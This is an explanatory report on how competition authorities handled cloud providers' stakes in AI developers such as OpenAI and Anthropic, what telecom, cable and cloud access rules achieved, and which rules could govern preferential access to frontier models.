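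The CMA never tested its concerns about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It thought Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models in cloud services and office software, where Microsoft was already strong. It also thought the partnership might weaken competition to sell computing capacity to developers, and competition between the two companies' own models and chatbots. It wrote that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". The Amazon and Google decisions contain no assessment of harm either.

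### Germany, Brussels and two smaller deals

The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided in November 2023 that merger control did not apply to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It thought Microsoft might have gained significant influence over OpenAI with its first investment in 2019, but OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at that time. It said it would look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

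The European Commission applied a stricter test, because EU merger law covers only deals that give lasting control. In June 2024 its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The Commission then used its antitrust powers to ask the companies whether their exclusivity clauses could harm competitors. It has not announced a formal case, and the main exclusive rights ended in April 2026.

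In 2024 the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's small investment in Mistral, a French developer. In the same decision, however, it said that a contract to supply computing capacity can create material influence if the developer becomes dependent on the supplier.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, another developer, and licensed its models. The CMA treated this as a merger and cleared it in September 2024, finding that Inflection was too weak a competitor for the deal to do much harm. In the AI deal that got a ruling on competition, Microsoft took over a team without needing a stake in the company. An authority can more easily identify a change of control when the employees and their work move to the buyer.

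### The FTC's three concerns

FTC staff were not limited by merger thresholds, because they were writing a study. Their January 2025 report described three ways in which the partnerships could affect competition:

- They could make it harder for other companies to get computing capacity and skilled engineers.
- They could raise the cost of leaving a cloud provider, through contract terms or technical dependence.
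- They could give the cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that their competitors do not have.

The commissioners disagreed about how much weight these concerns deserved. Lina Khan, then the chair, endorsed all three when she announced the report. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) welcomed the factual findings as more detailed than anything previously available, but dissented from Section 5, in which staff discussed what might go wrong. It also called the report a set of "snapshots" and suggested studying whether contracts between AI companies might lead to restrictions on free speech. Andrew Ferguson joined Holyoak's statement and wrote his own, warning against both rushing to regulate AI and letting large technology companies control the startups that might challenge them.

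Ferguson became chair three days later, and the FTC has brought no publicly known case over the three partnerships since then. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance under the new administration uncertain. The two dissenters had agreed with staff about the facts, so they mostly disagreed about whether possible harms justified a warning before there was evidence of actual harm.

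### Google's AI stakes in the search case

The closest any authority came to undoing an AI investment was in the US Justice Department's internet search case against Google. After winning the case in 2024, the department asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department worried that AI products might become the main competitors to search, and Google would then own part of its competition.

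Anthropic objected, telling the court that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its request that Google sell its AI stakes and asked only for advance notice of future investments, citing a risk of unintended consequences for the AI industry. Mehta's ruling that September did not order Google to sell any of them.

This episode shows that such a stake is awkward to undo, because losing the money may harm the developer that the sale is supposed to free from its investor. That argument was strongest in early 2025, when Anthropic was smaller and needed cash from a few large backers. Shareholders in a listed company can sell to the public over time, so a forced sale would now harm Anthropic less, although a large one could still depress its share price.

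### The ChatGPT subscribers' case

Private plaintiffs do not need to meet a merger threshold to sue. On 13 October 2025, a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a federal court in California. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), they alleged that Microsoft had used its exclusive contract to restrict the computing capacity of OpenAI, a competitor. They argued that OpenAI therefore charged more for ChatGPT, up to 100 to 200 times competitors' prices per token during a price war in February 2025. They asked for triple damages and for Microsoft to divest or separate its generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025).

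Their theory differs from ordinary foreclosure because the alleged victim was the partner itself. The CMA's finding that Microsoft's control of computing had affected OpenAI's sales gives this some support. But Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue and profits, so holding ChatGPT back would have reduced Microsoft's own income. The price comparison is also weak evidence, since OpenAI could have charged more simply because ChatGPT was popular.

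At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft argued mainly that the plaintiffs' injury was indirect and speculative because they had bought ChatGPT from OpenAI and nothing from Microsoft (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). It asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration, a private process without a public trial.

Judge Pitts dismissed the antitrust claim against Microsoft, which was the more important issue, but refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, so any surviving claims will stay in open court. If the judge accepted Microsoft's argument about indirect injury, the ruling does not settle whether Microsoft's exclusive contract harmed competition. US federal law generally lets only direct buyers claim antitrust damages,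 which would make OpenAI the more natural plaintiff. But OpenAI has little reason to sue a shareholder that still supplies much of its computing capacity.

### Inquiries open in December 2026

No authority has publicly announced an inquiry into this year's largest investments, which are Amazon's and Nvidia's in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that no authority is examining them, because authorities often examine deals without announcing it. Microsoft's February 2023 briefing note to the CMA became public only when the CMA published its decision two years later.

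US and European authorities have paid more attention to Nvidia's other deals. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured a deal with Groq, a designer of AI chips, to avoid merger review. The department opened the inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal in December 2025, according to a New York Times report cited in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder and several other executives, but did not buy the company. Investigators could seek fines but probably would not try to undo the deal.

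The Groq inquiry raises the same legal problem as the partnerships. Nvidia can point to a non-exclusive licence and the fact that Groq still exists, just as Amazon and Google can point to non-voting shares and non-exclusive contracts. The department would have to argue that the arrangement still worked like a merger. If it succeeded, lawyers could try a similar argument against an investor that gets much of a developer's value without acquiring control.

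Other Nvidia cases are further along or more conventional. The French competition authority said in July that its long investigation of the company was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The Justice Department is still looking at the Hugging Face purchase.

Several authorities outside the US and Europe have studied the AI industry as a whole. South Korea's authority published a report on generative AI in December 2024, Japan's in June 2025 and India's in October 2025. All three discuss how control of computing power, data or distribution could hold back competitors. Brazil's authority opened preliminary inquiries in 2024 into whether companies should have notified it of several AI deals. None of this work has led to a publicly known order against an investor in OpenAI or Anthropic.

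### Reviewing deals below the thresholds

Many countries require companies to notify authorities of a merger only if both companies already have substantial sales. This works badly for AI, where a company with little revenue can be strategically important. Bologa cites Hugging Face, which has annual revenue of only $150 million. The European Commission would not normally review its sale, because at least two of the companies in a deal usually need EU turnover above €250 million each. Ten civil society organisations have written to European authorities asking them to investigate anyway.

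Some national authorities have call-in powers, which let them review deals below the normal thresholds. They can then refer those deals to the Commission. The Commission used to accept referrals even from countries that had no power to review a deal themselves, which is how it came to review Illumina's purchase of Grail. The Court of Justice ended that practice in September 2024, so call-in powers became the main way for such deals to reach the Commission.

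Nvidia is now challenging that route in court. It bought Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software shares out work among AI chips, and Italy used its call-in power to refer the deal to the Commission. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024, but Nvidia still disputes the Commission's right to review it. An EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, companies will find it easier to predict which deals Brussels can examine, and the Commission will probably find it harder to review the Hugging Face deal. If Nvidia loses, a national authority with the right powers could refer that deal.

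The ruling will matter much less for minority stakes. A deal can be referred to the Commission only if it gives lasting control, and none of the stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic is known to do so. A win would help the Commission review acquisitions by Nvidia, but not Amazon's or Google's non-voting shares.

Since January 2025 the UK's CMA has also been able to review a deal if one company has at least a third of the UK supply of some product and more than £350 million in UK turnover, provided the other company has a link to the UK. Google's search business alone would meet the first part of this test. Google is therefore unlikely to avoid review on size grounds, as Amazon did, and the CMA would have to decide again whether Google has material influence.

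### Why the reviews ended at jurisdiction

The basic reason is that merger law tests for control, while the partnerships give their investors access. An investor that wants to resell a model, learn from it or get it early can negotiate those rights in a contract, without votes or a board seat. Non-voting shares suited Amazon and Google commercially, and also made it much harder for an authority to find that they had influence. No public evidence shows that the companies chose them for that purpose, though their lawyers would probably have noticed the effect.

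Timing mattered nearly as much. Microsoft gained its influence in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK and had no substantial business in Germany. By the time ChatGPT made the partnership important, the UK time limit for reviewing it had passed. An authority that waits for evidence of market power may therefore be too late to act. Amazon could perhaps argue similarly that any influence it has over Anthropic dates from its first investments in 2023 and 2024.

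Secrecy and changing contracts made the authorities' reviews harder. The CMA learned of Google's side letter by accident, in another company's case. It also relied partly on terms that Microsoft and OpenAI had renegotiated during its inquiry. The new terms immediately gave OpenAI more freedom, but the CMA had no order to enforce if the companies later changed them back.

Politics is a less convincing explanation. The CMA had already ended its Amazon and Google cases in 2024, at the same stage as the Microsoft case, and Germany's authority had come to a similar conclusion about Microsoft more than a year before the CMA did. The UK government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, did replace the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, in January 2025, six weeks before the Microsoft decision.

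Rules on agreements and dominant firms apply without a change of control, so they avoided most of these obstacles. The Commission's questions about Microsoft's exclusivity were the clearest attempt to use these rules. Such a case requires evidence of actual or likely harm, which takes years to gather, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights less than two years after the Commission asked about them.

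## What did access rules for telephone, cable and cloud services achieve?

Access rules for telephone lines and cable channels let new competitors in. They did so most reliably when the shared product changed slowly, outsiders could measure its quality, and a regulator had the power and staff to act on complaints. Economists still disagree about whether the rules lowered prices and how much investment they discouraged. The rules for cloud services are too new to judge.

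### Equal access to long-distance calls

Until 1984, AT&T owned most of America's local telephone networks and the country's largest long-distance service. Competitors such as MCI needed those networks to reach customers. Most MCI customers had to dial a local number and an access code before the number they wanted, while AT&T's customers only had to dial 1.

AT&T's antitrust settlement with the government, which took effect on 1 January 1984, separated its local and long-distance businesses. Seven new regional companies took over the local networks and had to give every long-distance company connections equal to AT&T's in type, quality and price. Where an exchange could not yet do this, AT&T's competitors got a 55 percent discount on connection charges. Many customers never chose a long-distance company, and at first they stayed with AT&T. In 1985 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC),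 the US telecoms regulator, told local companies to divide these customers among the carriers in proportion to the choices other customers had made.

The regional companies had little reason to cheat, because they could not sell long-distance service themselves and gained nothing by favouring AT&T. Structural separation reduces the incentive to cheat by putting the bottleneck and the competing business under different owners. But in this case it also kept seven strong potential competitors out of the long-distance market.

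AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s. Prices also fell, but it is less clear that competition was the reason. *Postdivestiture Long-Distance Competition in the United States* (Taylor and Taylor, 1993) attributed the lower prices to cuts in the regulated fees that long-distance companies paid to local networks. *The Failure of Antitrust and Regulation to Establish Competition in Long-Distance Telephone Services* (MacAvoy, 1996) argued that the three largest carriers did not compete hard on price even after AT&T lost customers.

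### Separate subsidiaries and the Computer Inquiries

Telephone companies also wanted to sell services that ran over their own lines, such as voicemail and online databases, in competition with companies that depended on those lines. The FCC dealt with this in three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries. Under the second, decided in 1980, AT&T could sell such services only through a separate subsidiary, which had to get its lines on the same terms as outsiders.

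In 1986 the FCC decided that separation cost too much, because the two businesses could not share staff and equipment. It let the telephone companies sell these services directly if they gave competitors equally good connections.

Rules requiring equal connections proved harder to enforce than rules requiring separate companies. In 1991 Georgia's regulator found that BellSouth, one of the regional companies, had held back network features that competing voicemail companies needed until it was ready to sell voicemail itself. A federal appeals court sent the FCC's new rules back in 1990 and again in 1994, partly because the FCC had not shown that they would prevent this kind of favouritism. A model developer that launches its own application could hold back features in the same way, since it decides when other application companies get them.

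Thousands of internet service providers started up in the 1990s using ordinary telephone lines. The access rules probably helped, but so did flat-rate local calls, and the two effects are hard to separate. In 2005, the FCC lifted most of these rules for telephone companies' broadband services.

### Leasing the local network

Congress tried to bring competition to local calls with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act required incumbent phone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, such as the wire into a customer's home. This is called unbundling. Regulators set the price at roughly what each part would cost in an efficient modern network. The regional Bell companies could offer long-distance service to their own customers only after meeting a 14-point checklist, which gave them some reason to cooperate.

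They also had a reason to sue, and judges threw out important parts of the FCC's leasing rules in 1999, 2002 and 2004. The FCC then began to phase out the cheapest form of leasing, in which a competitor rented everything it needed to serve a customer. By that time competitors served nearly a fifth of US telephone lines, many of which they rented.

*Do Unbundling Policies Discourage CLEC Facilities-Based Investment?* (Crandall, Ingraham and Singer, 2004) compared states and found that competing phone companies built more lines, relative to the number they leased, where leasing cost more. *Quantifying the Benefits of Entry into Local Phone Service* (Economides, Seim and Viard, 2008) found that New York households had gained from the entry of new phone companies, mostly through a wider choice of plans. Both findings can be right, because cheap leasing may help customers now and still discourage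 competitors from building networks.

### Openreach

In the UK, BT owned most of the telephone lines into homes and competed with companies that rented them. In 2005 the regulator, Ofcom, was considering a full market investigation. To avoid one, BT made legally binding promises and created Openreach, a division with its own managers and bonuses, to run the local network. BT still owned Openreach, so economists call this functional separation.

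Under the central promise, "equivalence of inputs", Openreach had to supply BT's own retail business and its competitors with the same products, at the same price, on the same timescale and through the same ordering systems. Anything that made the service worse for competitors would therefore also make it worse for BT.

The number of lines that competitors ran with their own equipment rose from about 200,000 at the end of 2005 to more than 5 million three years later. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) found that this competition made broadband faster but did little to increase the number of households that had it.

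Ofcom had to keep intervening in the arrangement. It set minimum standards for repairs and installations in 2014. In 2017 it fined BT £42 million for underpaying compensation owed to competitors when Openreach installed high-speed business lines late. That year BT also agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company, after competitors complained that BT was investing too little in the network.

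*Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) used data from 20 European countries and found that stricter access rules reduced telecoms investment. In the UK, only about 3 percent of homes and businesses could get a full-fibre line in 2017. Ofcom later controlled prices on new fibre lines less tightly, and coverage had passed two-thirds by 2024. Competition from other fibre builders also contributed, so the effect of the pricing change is uncertain.

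### Cable channels and the 5 percent rule

US cable television is the closest match to equity partnerships because its access rules depended on ownership. In the early 1990s, cable operators part-owned many popular channels, and a satellite company could hardly attract subscribers without those channels. The Cable Act of 1992 required satellite-delivered channels part-owned by a cable operator to deal fairly with that operator's competitors. A channel could charge a competitor more only for reasons such as higher costs or smaller volumes. The Act also banned most exclusive contracts between cable operators and these channels.

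The FCC set the ownership threshold at 5 percent and counted non-voting shares. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic would be far above that, although the CMA found that Google's stake did not give it material influence. With a fixed threshold, the regulator does not have to prove influence, but the rule also applies to investors who have none.

Cable operators' share of pay-television customers fell from about 95 percent in 1992 to about 57 percent in 2012, partly because satellite technology improved. The most convincing evidence that the rule also contributed comes from Philadelphia, where Comcast, a cable operator, kept its sports channel from satellite companies. It could do this because the rule exempted channels that travelled only by land line. The FCC estimated that about 40 percent fewer households there subscribed to satellite television than it would otherwise have expected.

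The ban on exclusive contracts was due to end in 2002. The FCC renewed it twice and then let it lapse in October 2012, when cable operators had stakes in only about 14 percent of national satellite channels. The agency kept the other rules and has since judged exclusive contracts case by case.

*The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2018) found that common ownership of a regional sports channel and a TV distributor removed a profit margin that customers would otherwise have paid, but also gave the owner a reason to withhold the channel from competitors. AI partnerships involve the same trade-off, which favours a rule that bans withholding but allows common ownership.

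### Arbitration at Comcast

Comcast took control of NBCUniversal, which owned many channels, in January 2011. For seven years, a condition of the FCC's approval let competing distributors demand arbitration if they could not agree on a price for the channels. Each company made a final offer and the arbitrator had to choose one of them, which discouraged extreme offers. A distributor that already carried the channels kept them during the dispute. Turner later promised distributors similar arbitration terms in the AT&T case.

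Few distributors are known to have used the arbitration. The threat of it may have been enough, or it may have been too expensive for small companies.

Disagreements about quality went to the FCC and took much longer. Comcast had promised to include independent news channels wherever it grouped news channels in its line-up. Bloomberg complained in June 2011 that Comcast was not doing so, and the FCC issued its final ruling in September 2013.

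As part of the same deal, the Justice Department made Comcast give up its votes and board seats at Hulu, a streaming service part-owned by NBCUniversal, but let it keep its share of the profits. Amazon's and Google's positions at Anthropic look similar, except that they are set only by contract rather than by a legal order.

### The UK's cloud market

Cloud rules mostly help customers leave a provider. They do not oblige anyone to supply a particular product to a competitor.

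The CMA finished a long inquiry into cloud services on 31 July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40 percent of UK customers' cloud spending and significant market power, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). It identified three problems:

- Customers paid egress fees, which are charges for moving data out of a cloud.
- Technical differences made it hard to switch clouds or use several at once.
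- Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its business software than it charged its own Azure customers.

The third problem most resembles preferential access to a model, because a company that owned an input charged its own cloud's customers less for it than it charged competing clouds.

The inquiry group could have imposed remedies but instead recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding conduct rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to start investigations into whether to give them that status, and accepted voluntary steps from the two companies. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who used to work at Amazon, took no part in the decision.

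AWS and Microsoft agreed to stop charging egress fees to UK customers who switch providers, to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. By October they had dropped the switching fees and begun the direct connections, starting with Google (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). The CMA wanted more progress on managing logins across clouds and on moving software between them. In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on both (CMA, 2026, *Business software and cloud services*). It plans another update in spring 2027 and has kept the option of a full investigation.

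Opinion on the voluntary approach is divided. CCIA (2026), an industry association, welcomed the CMA's decision to avoid broad rules that it thought would have impeded investment. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, expected questions about whether the CMA was making too little use of its new powers. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, Mark Boost, who runs the small UK cloud provider Civo, doubted that voluntary arrangements would have a real impact. The results so far partly support both sides. The companies acted on egress fees within months, but in March the CMA had found no material progress on Microsoft's software prices, where it had no voluntary offer to accept.

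The CMA is using its stronger powers on that problem. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and it must decide by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026). It would look early on at the prices competing clouds pay and at whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. That could help a developer such as Anthropic sell its assistant to companies that use Office.

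### Switching rules in the EU

The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to remove commercial, technical and contractual obstacles to switching. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, notes that several costs remain, including penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early and the work of rebuilding features that the new cloud lacks. Providers can still pass on their actual egress costs when a customer uses two clouds in parallel.

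A company that keeps its data with Amazon and sends requests to a model on Azure is using clouds in parallel, but egress fees are a minor cost for text. A million tokens is about 4 megabytes, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent to move at an assumed 10 cents a gigabyte. Anthropic charges $8 to process that much input with Mythos 5.2. Security approval and separate logins for a second cloud are bigger obstacles.

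The Data Act also gives customers no right to take the model with them when they switch cloud providers. They can export their documents and settings, but the weights belong to the developer. Switching rules are therefore useful only if the same model, or one nearly as good, is sold elsewhere. OpenAI's April 2026 contract with Microsoft probably did more for OpenAI customers' choice of cloud than the Act could have.

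A Commission proposal called the Digital Omnibus would amend the Act and several other laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). EU member states agreed their negotiating position on it in October.

### Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets conduct rules for the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services the act covers. The companies have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft objected that the Commission had left out Google's cloud, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*.

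Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's cloud service met the numerical thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Individual users are hard to count because cloud providers mostly sign contracts with businesses. The European Commission therefore opened investigations in November 2025 and relied on evidence of lock-in, size and a long-standing lead. Its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* adds that large investments in AI services reinforce the two companies' position.

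The Commission had gone further in its preliminary findings in June, calling AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" (European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026)). A year earlier, the CMA thought AI had limited influence on cloud competition but expected that influence to grow because of the close ties between cloud providers and developers (City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*). If the Commission is right, early or exclusive access to a model now helps a provider win cloud customers more than it did when Microsoft was the only cloud provider offering OpenAI's models.

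The DMA's duties fit this problem only partly. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, points to two that clearly apply. Gatekeepers may not restrict customers from switching between services offered on their platforms, and they must let customers move their data continuously. Few of the other duties suit cloud services.

The DMA's ban on using business customers' non-public data to compete with them could stop a cloud provider from using what it sees of a developer's marketplace sales to promote its own models. However, the DMA's duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not clouds, so it would not require Microsoft to share Azure's head start on OpenAI's products. The designation does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic. A third investigation, into whether the DMA's rules are adequate for cloud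 services, is still open.

### Would the same rules work for a model?

The table compares the conditions that helped these rules work with the market for frontier models in December 2026.

| Condition | Telephone and cable | Cloud | Frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable product | A line or channel stayed much the same for years | Storage and basic computing are stable; specialised services vary | New versions every two or three months |
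| Measurable quality | Repair times, dialling, whether a channel was on | Fees and connections are easy to check; compatibility is harder | Release dates and prices are easy to check; the quality of answers is expensive to compare |
| Regulator | The FCC, Ofcom and a supervising judge | The CMA, mostly by agreement; the Commission under the DMA | None with a specific duty to police equal supply |

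Frequent new versions make some kinds of regulation harder to apply to AI models than others. Regulators spent years estimating the cost of a leased telephone line, and a model would be obsolete before they finished a similar estimate for it. Openreach's equivalence rule is a better fit because it applied to whatever BT's own business received. A similar rule could apply to each new model on the day of its release without anyone redefining the product.

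A breach on timing would be easy to detect, since anyone can compare the dates on which two clouds begin selling a model. A breach on quality would be much harder to detect, because two clouds could run identical weights but set different usage limits, filters or speeds. If a model completed 60 percent of test tasks on one cloud and 59 percent on another, a tester would need about 18,000 tasks on each cloud to be reasonably sure that the gap was not chance. At Artificial Analysis's cost of $26.54 per task for Fable 5.2, one such comparison would cost almost $1 million. Using the same tasks on both clouds would reduce the number needed, and an inspector with access to both clouds' settings could find a difference far more cheaply.

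How quickly a rule is enforced matters as much as the rule itself. Bloomberg waited 27 months for a final ruling, while Anthropic released three versions of Fable in about five months. Arbitration that keeps supply going during a dispute, as at Comcast, would protect an existing customer from losing a model, but it would do much less for a newcomer, which has no supply to continue.

Investment risk also differs, because a telephone line can earn money for decades, which spreads the loss from a slightly lower regulated price over many years. A developer may have only a few months to recover the cost of a model before a better one appears. A price cap could therefore do more harm than in telecoms, though a rule requiring equal timing of access would still let the developer set its price.

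Telephone and cable regulators could also assume that anyone who paid should be able to connect. That assumption fails for models such as Mythos 5.2, which some paying customers could use for attacks. A non-discrimination duty would need a security exception, and the developer would know far more than the regulator about when it applied. BellSouth's competitors in Georgia could show that the missing voicemail features existed and worked. A company refused a restricted model would instead have to argue about how dangerous it might be if given access, a judgement no telecoms regulator had to make.

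## Which rules could govern preferential access?

No single rule would have dealt with the two best-known cases of preferential access in 2026. Azure's head start on OpenAI's products is a term in a commercial contract, so a time limit or a non-discrimination duty could shorten or end it. Anthropic's choice of Glasswing members was a security decision, so published criteria and a right of appeal would have mattered more. Separating cloud companies from model developers, the most drastic proposal, would have changed little in either case.

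The broadest official proposal is the UK CMA's September 2023 list of seven principles for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. One principle was "ongoing ready access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions". Another, fair dealing, ruled out anti-competitive favouritism towards a company's own products. The final list of April 2024 had six principles, according to techUK's *The UK's Competition Authority seeks to address concerns*, and no longer listed the flexibility to switch models separately.

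The principles are not binding, and they give uneven guidance on the two cases. Azure's head start looks like an unnecessary restriction because OpenAI can now supply any cloud, but Anthropic had a strong security reason to limit Mythos in April. The transparency principle covers the risks and limitations of a model's output, not the developer's contracts, so following it would not reveal how long Azure's head start lasts.

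### Compulsory notice of stakes and side letters

Under current law, authorities may not learn of an investor's rights for months or years, as happened with Google's side letter. A notice rule would require investors to send the authority their share terms, convertible notes and side letters within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. The US Justice Department made a narrower request in 2025, for notice of Google's future AI investments.

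Notifying an authority would take little work, because the contracts already exist. The authority would have learned how long Azure's head start lasts, but rival cloud providers would have learned nothing if the filing was confidential. In the Glasswing case, the authority would have learned which members owned part of Anthropic but not why Anthropic chose them.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes public disclosure instead. Its sample statute would require developers to post their prices, discounts, and policies on refusing customers and giving priority access. OpenAI would probably have to publish the length of Azure's head start, and Anthropic would have needed a written policy on whom to refuse access to Mythos. But publishing discounts could weaken competition. With only three or four strong developers, each would know immediately when another undercut it, so a price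 cut would win fewer customers. To avoid this, developers could publish their priority terms and file their discounts confidentially.

### Time limits on exclusivity

A time limit would let a partner keep its advantage for a fixed period. If OpenAI released a major model every 90 days, a 30-day limit would still make Azure the only cloud offering the newest one a third of the time. A seven-day limit would reduce that to about 8 percent, which would hardly influence a company choosing a cloud provider to use for several years. Neither limit would affect Microsoft's licence to build OpenAI's models into its own products.

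A deadline for releasing a model like Mythos would be dangerous, because it might arrive before defenders had fixed their software. A limit on how long the list of users can stay closed would be safer. If Anthropic had been obliged, after 90 days, to consider any applicant that met its security requirements, security companies could have applied from 6 July 2026, three months earlier than they did.

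The Justice Department could encourage such a limit without a new law. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that Glasswing risked breaking the US ban on anti-competitive agreements because its members shared information and best practices that outsiders could not get. However, members are not publicly known to have helped decide who else could join, which weakens the comparison with a boycott.

Singh's remedy is sensible even if the legal risk is small. Anthropic could have asked for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. Officials could have asked how long the exclusivity would last and how Anthropic would stop members from using Mythos to improve their commercial products. The department issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a company must request one, and a letter does not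 rule out a later lawsuit.

### A non-discrimination duty

Ramzanali and Rajan's main proposal is to prohibit developers from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in price, speed, usage limits or access to new versions. The duty would expressly cover customers that own part of the developer and companies in which the developer has invested. OpenAI's startup fund, for example, has backed Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models, which gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal startups.

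OpenAI would have to justify Azure's head start, perhaps as a return on Microsoft's early funding. A court might accept that, because the statute would prohibit only unreasonable differences. With Glasswing, a security startup could claim to be in the same position as CrowdStrike, and Anthropic could reply that CrowdStrike protects far more customers. Companies with the most users would probably win most of these arguments.

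The proposal would also stop developers from favouring affiliates when computing capacity is short. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC finding that one cloud provider gave a startup lower priority for leading chips to serve its partner. But their ban covers only capacity used to supply a model, so it would probably not help a startup that rents chips to train its own. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has a similar concern about cloud providers that give their own AI products preferential access to computing.

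The sample statute's security exception needs rewriting. The proposal is meant to let developers refuse customers who pose a security risk, but the draft, read literally, provides only that the law does not *require* developers to protect against malicious activity. A developer that withheld a dangerous model could still face a claim.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) argues that an auditor can start with things that are easy to count, such as response times, errors and refused requests. This responds to the common objection that regulators cannot measure service quality well enough to enforce equal treatment. The auditor would compare results for the developer's own applications with those for outside customers in the same region who pay for the same level of service. The developer would have to explain any gap of more than 15 percent that persisted over a seven-day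 window, and could point to a legitimate cause, such as running its application in the same data centre as the model.

These tests are much cheaper than comparing answers. If Azure refused 2 percent of requests for an OpenAI model and Amazon refused 2.3 percent, a tester would need to send about 37,000 requests to each cloud to be reasonably sure the difference was real. At about 300 tokens per request, the whole test would cost a few hundred dollars at current list prices, compared with almost $1 million to detect a small difference in the quality of answers.

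The reply is convincing for delays and usage limits but not for hidden changes to the model. Anthropic's original limits on Fable 5, for example, might not have affected response times. An auditor would need access to the developer's settings to find a change like that.

### Keeping a developer's secrets from an investor's model team

Ramzanali and Rajan would also bar a developer from using confidential information about a customer's application to compete with that customer. Developers need similar protection from their investors, since at least one investor planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

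An information barrier would require the investor to list the employees who may see the developer's weights, training methods and sales figures. Those employees could not work on the investor's own models until some time after leaving the project. An outside monitor would check the access records. The FTC imposed a similar barrier in 2017, when it let the chip company Broadcom buy Brocade, which makes network switches, on condition that Broadcom keep confidential information about Brocade's rival Cisco away from Brocade's staff.

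A barrier would not shorten Azure's head start, and it would conflict with Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology to build its own models. Removing that right would protect OpenAI but might leave customers with one fewer strong developer. The case for a barrier is stronger where the developer has not agreed to share its information. For example, a barrier could stop Amazon from passing Anthropic's demand forecasts to people who work with OpenAI.

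In the Glasswing case, an information barrier could have kept Google's and Amazon's security teams from telling their model teams what Mythos could do. The barrier would have needed an exception for software flaws, which members should be able to report widely. Anthropic changed its rules in May 2026 to let partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, according to Quartz (2026).

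Barriers have two main weaknesses. It is hard to prove that an engineer used something remembered from another project, and separating teams slows joint work on chips.

### Caps on stakes and separation of businesses

Narechania and Sitaraman propose treating cloud computing like a utility, using an antimonopoly approach that draws on the law of railways, telephones and other networks. They would structurally separate cloud providers from the businesses that build models and applications, so that a provider could not favour its own. They cite the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake.

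They prefer separation because it is easier to enforce than equal treatment. An authority can see whether a company is in a prohibited business, but to detect discrimination it must monitor conduct or wait for complaints, which customers may be afraid to make. They also argue against waiting until the technology settles, because by then the industry will be powerful enough to block regulation. They would not currently separate chips from cloud computing, since integrating the two may bring technical benefits.

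A March 2026 paper listed in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests a "Glass-Steagall for AI" as one option if the industry crashes. The name comes from the 1933 US law that separated commercial and investment banking.

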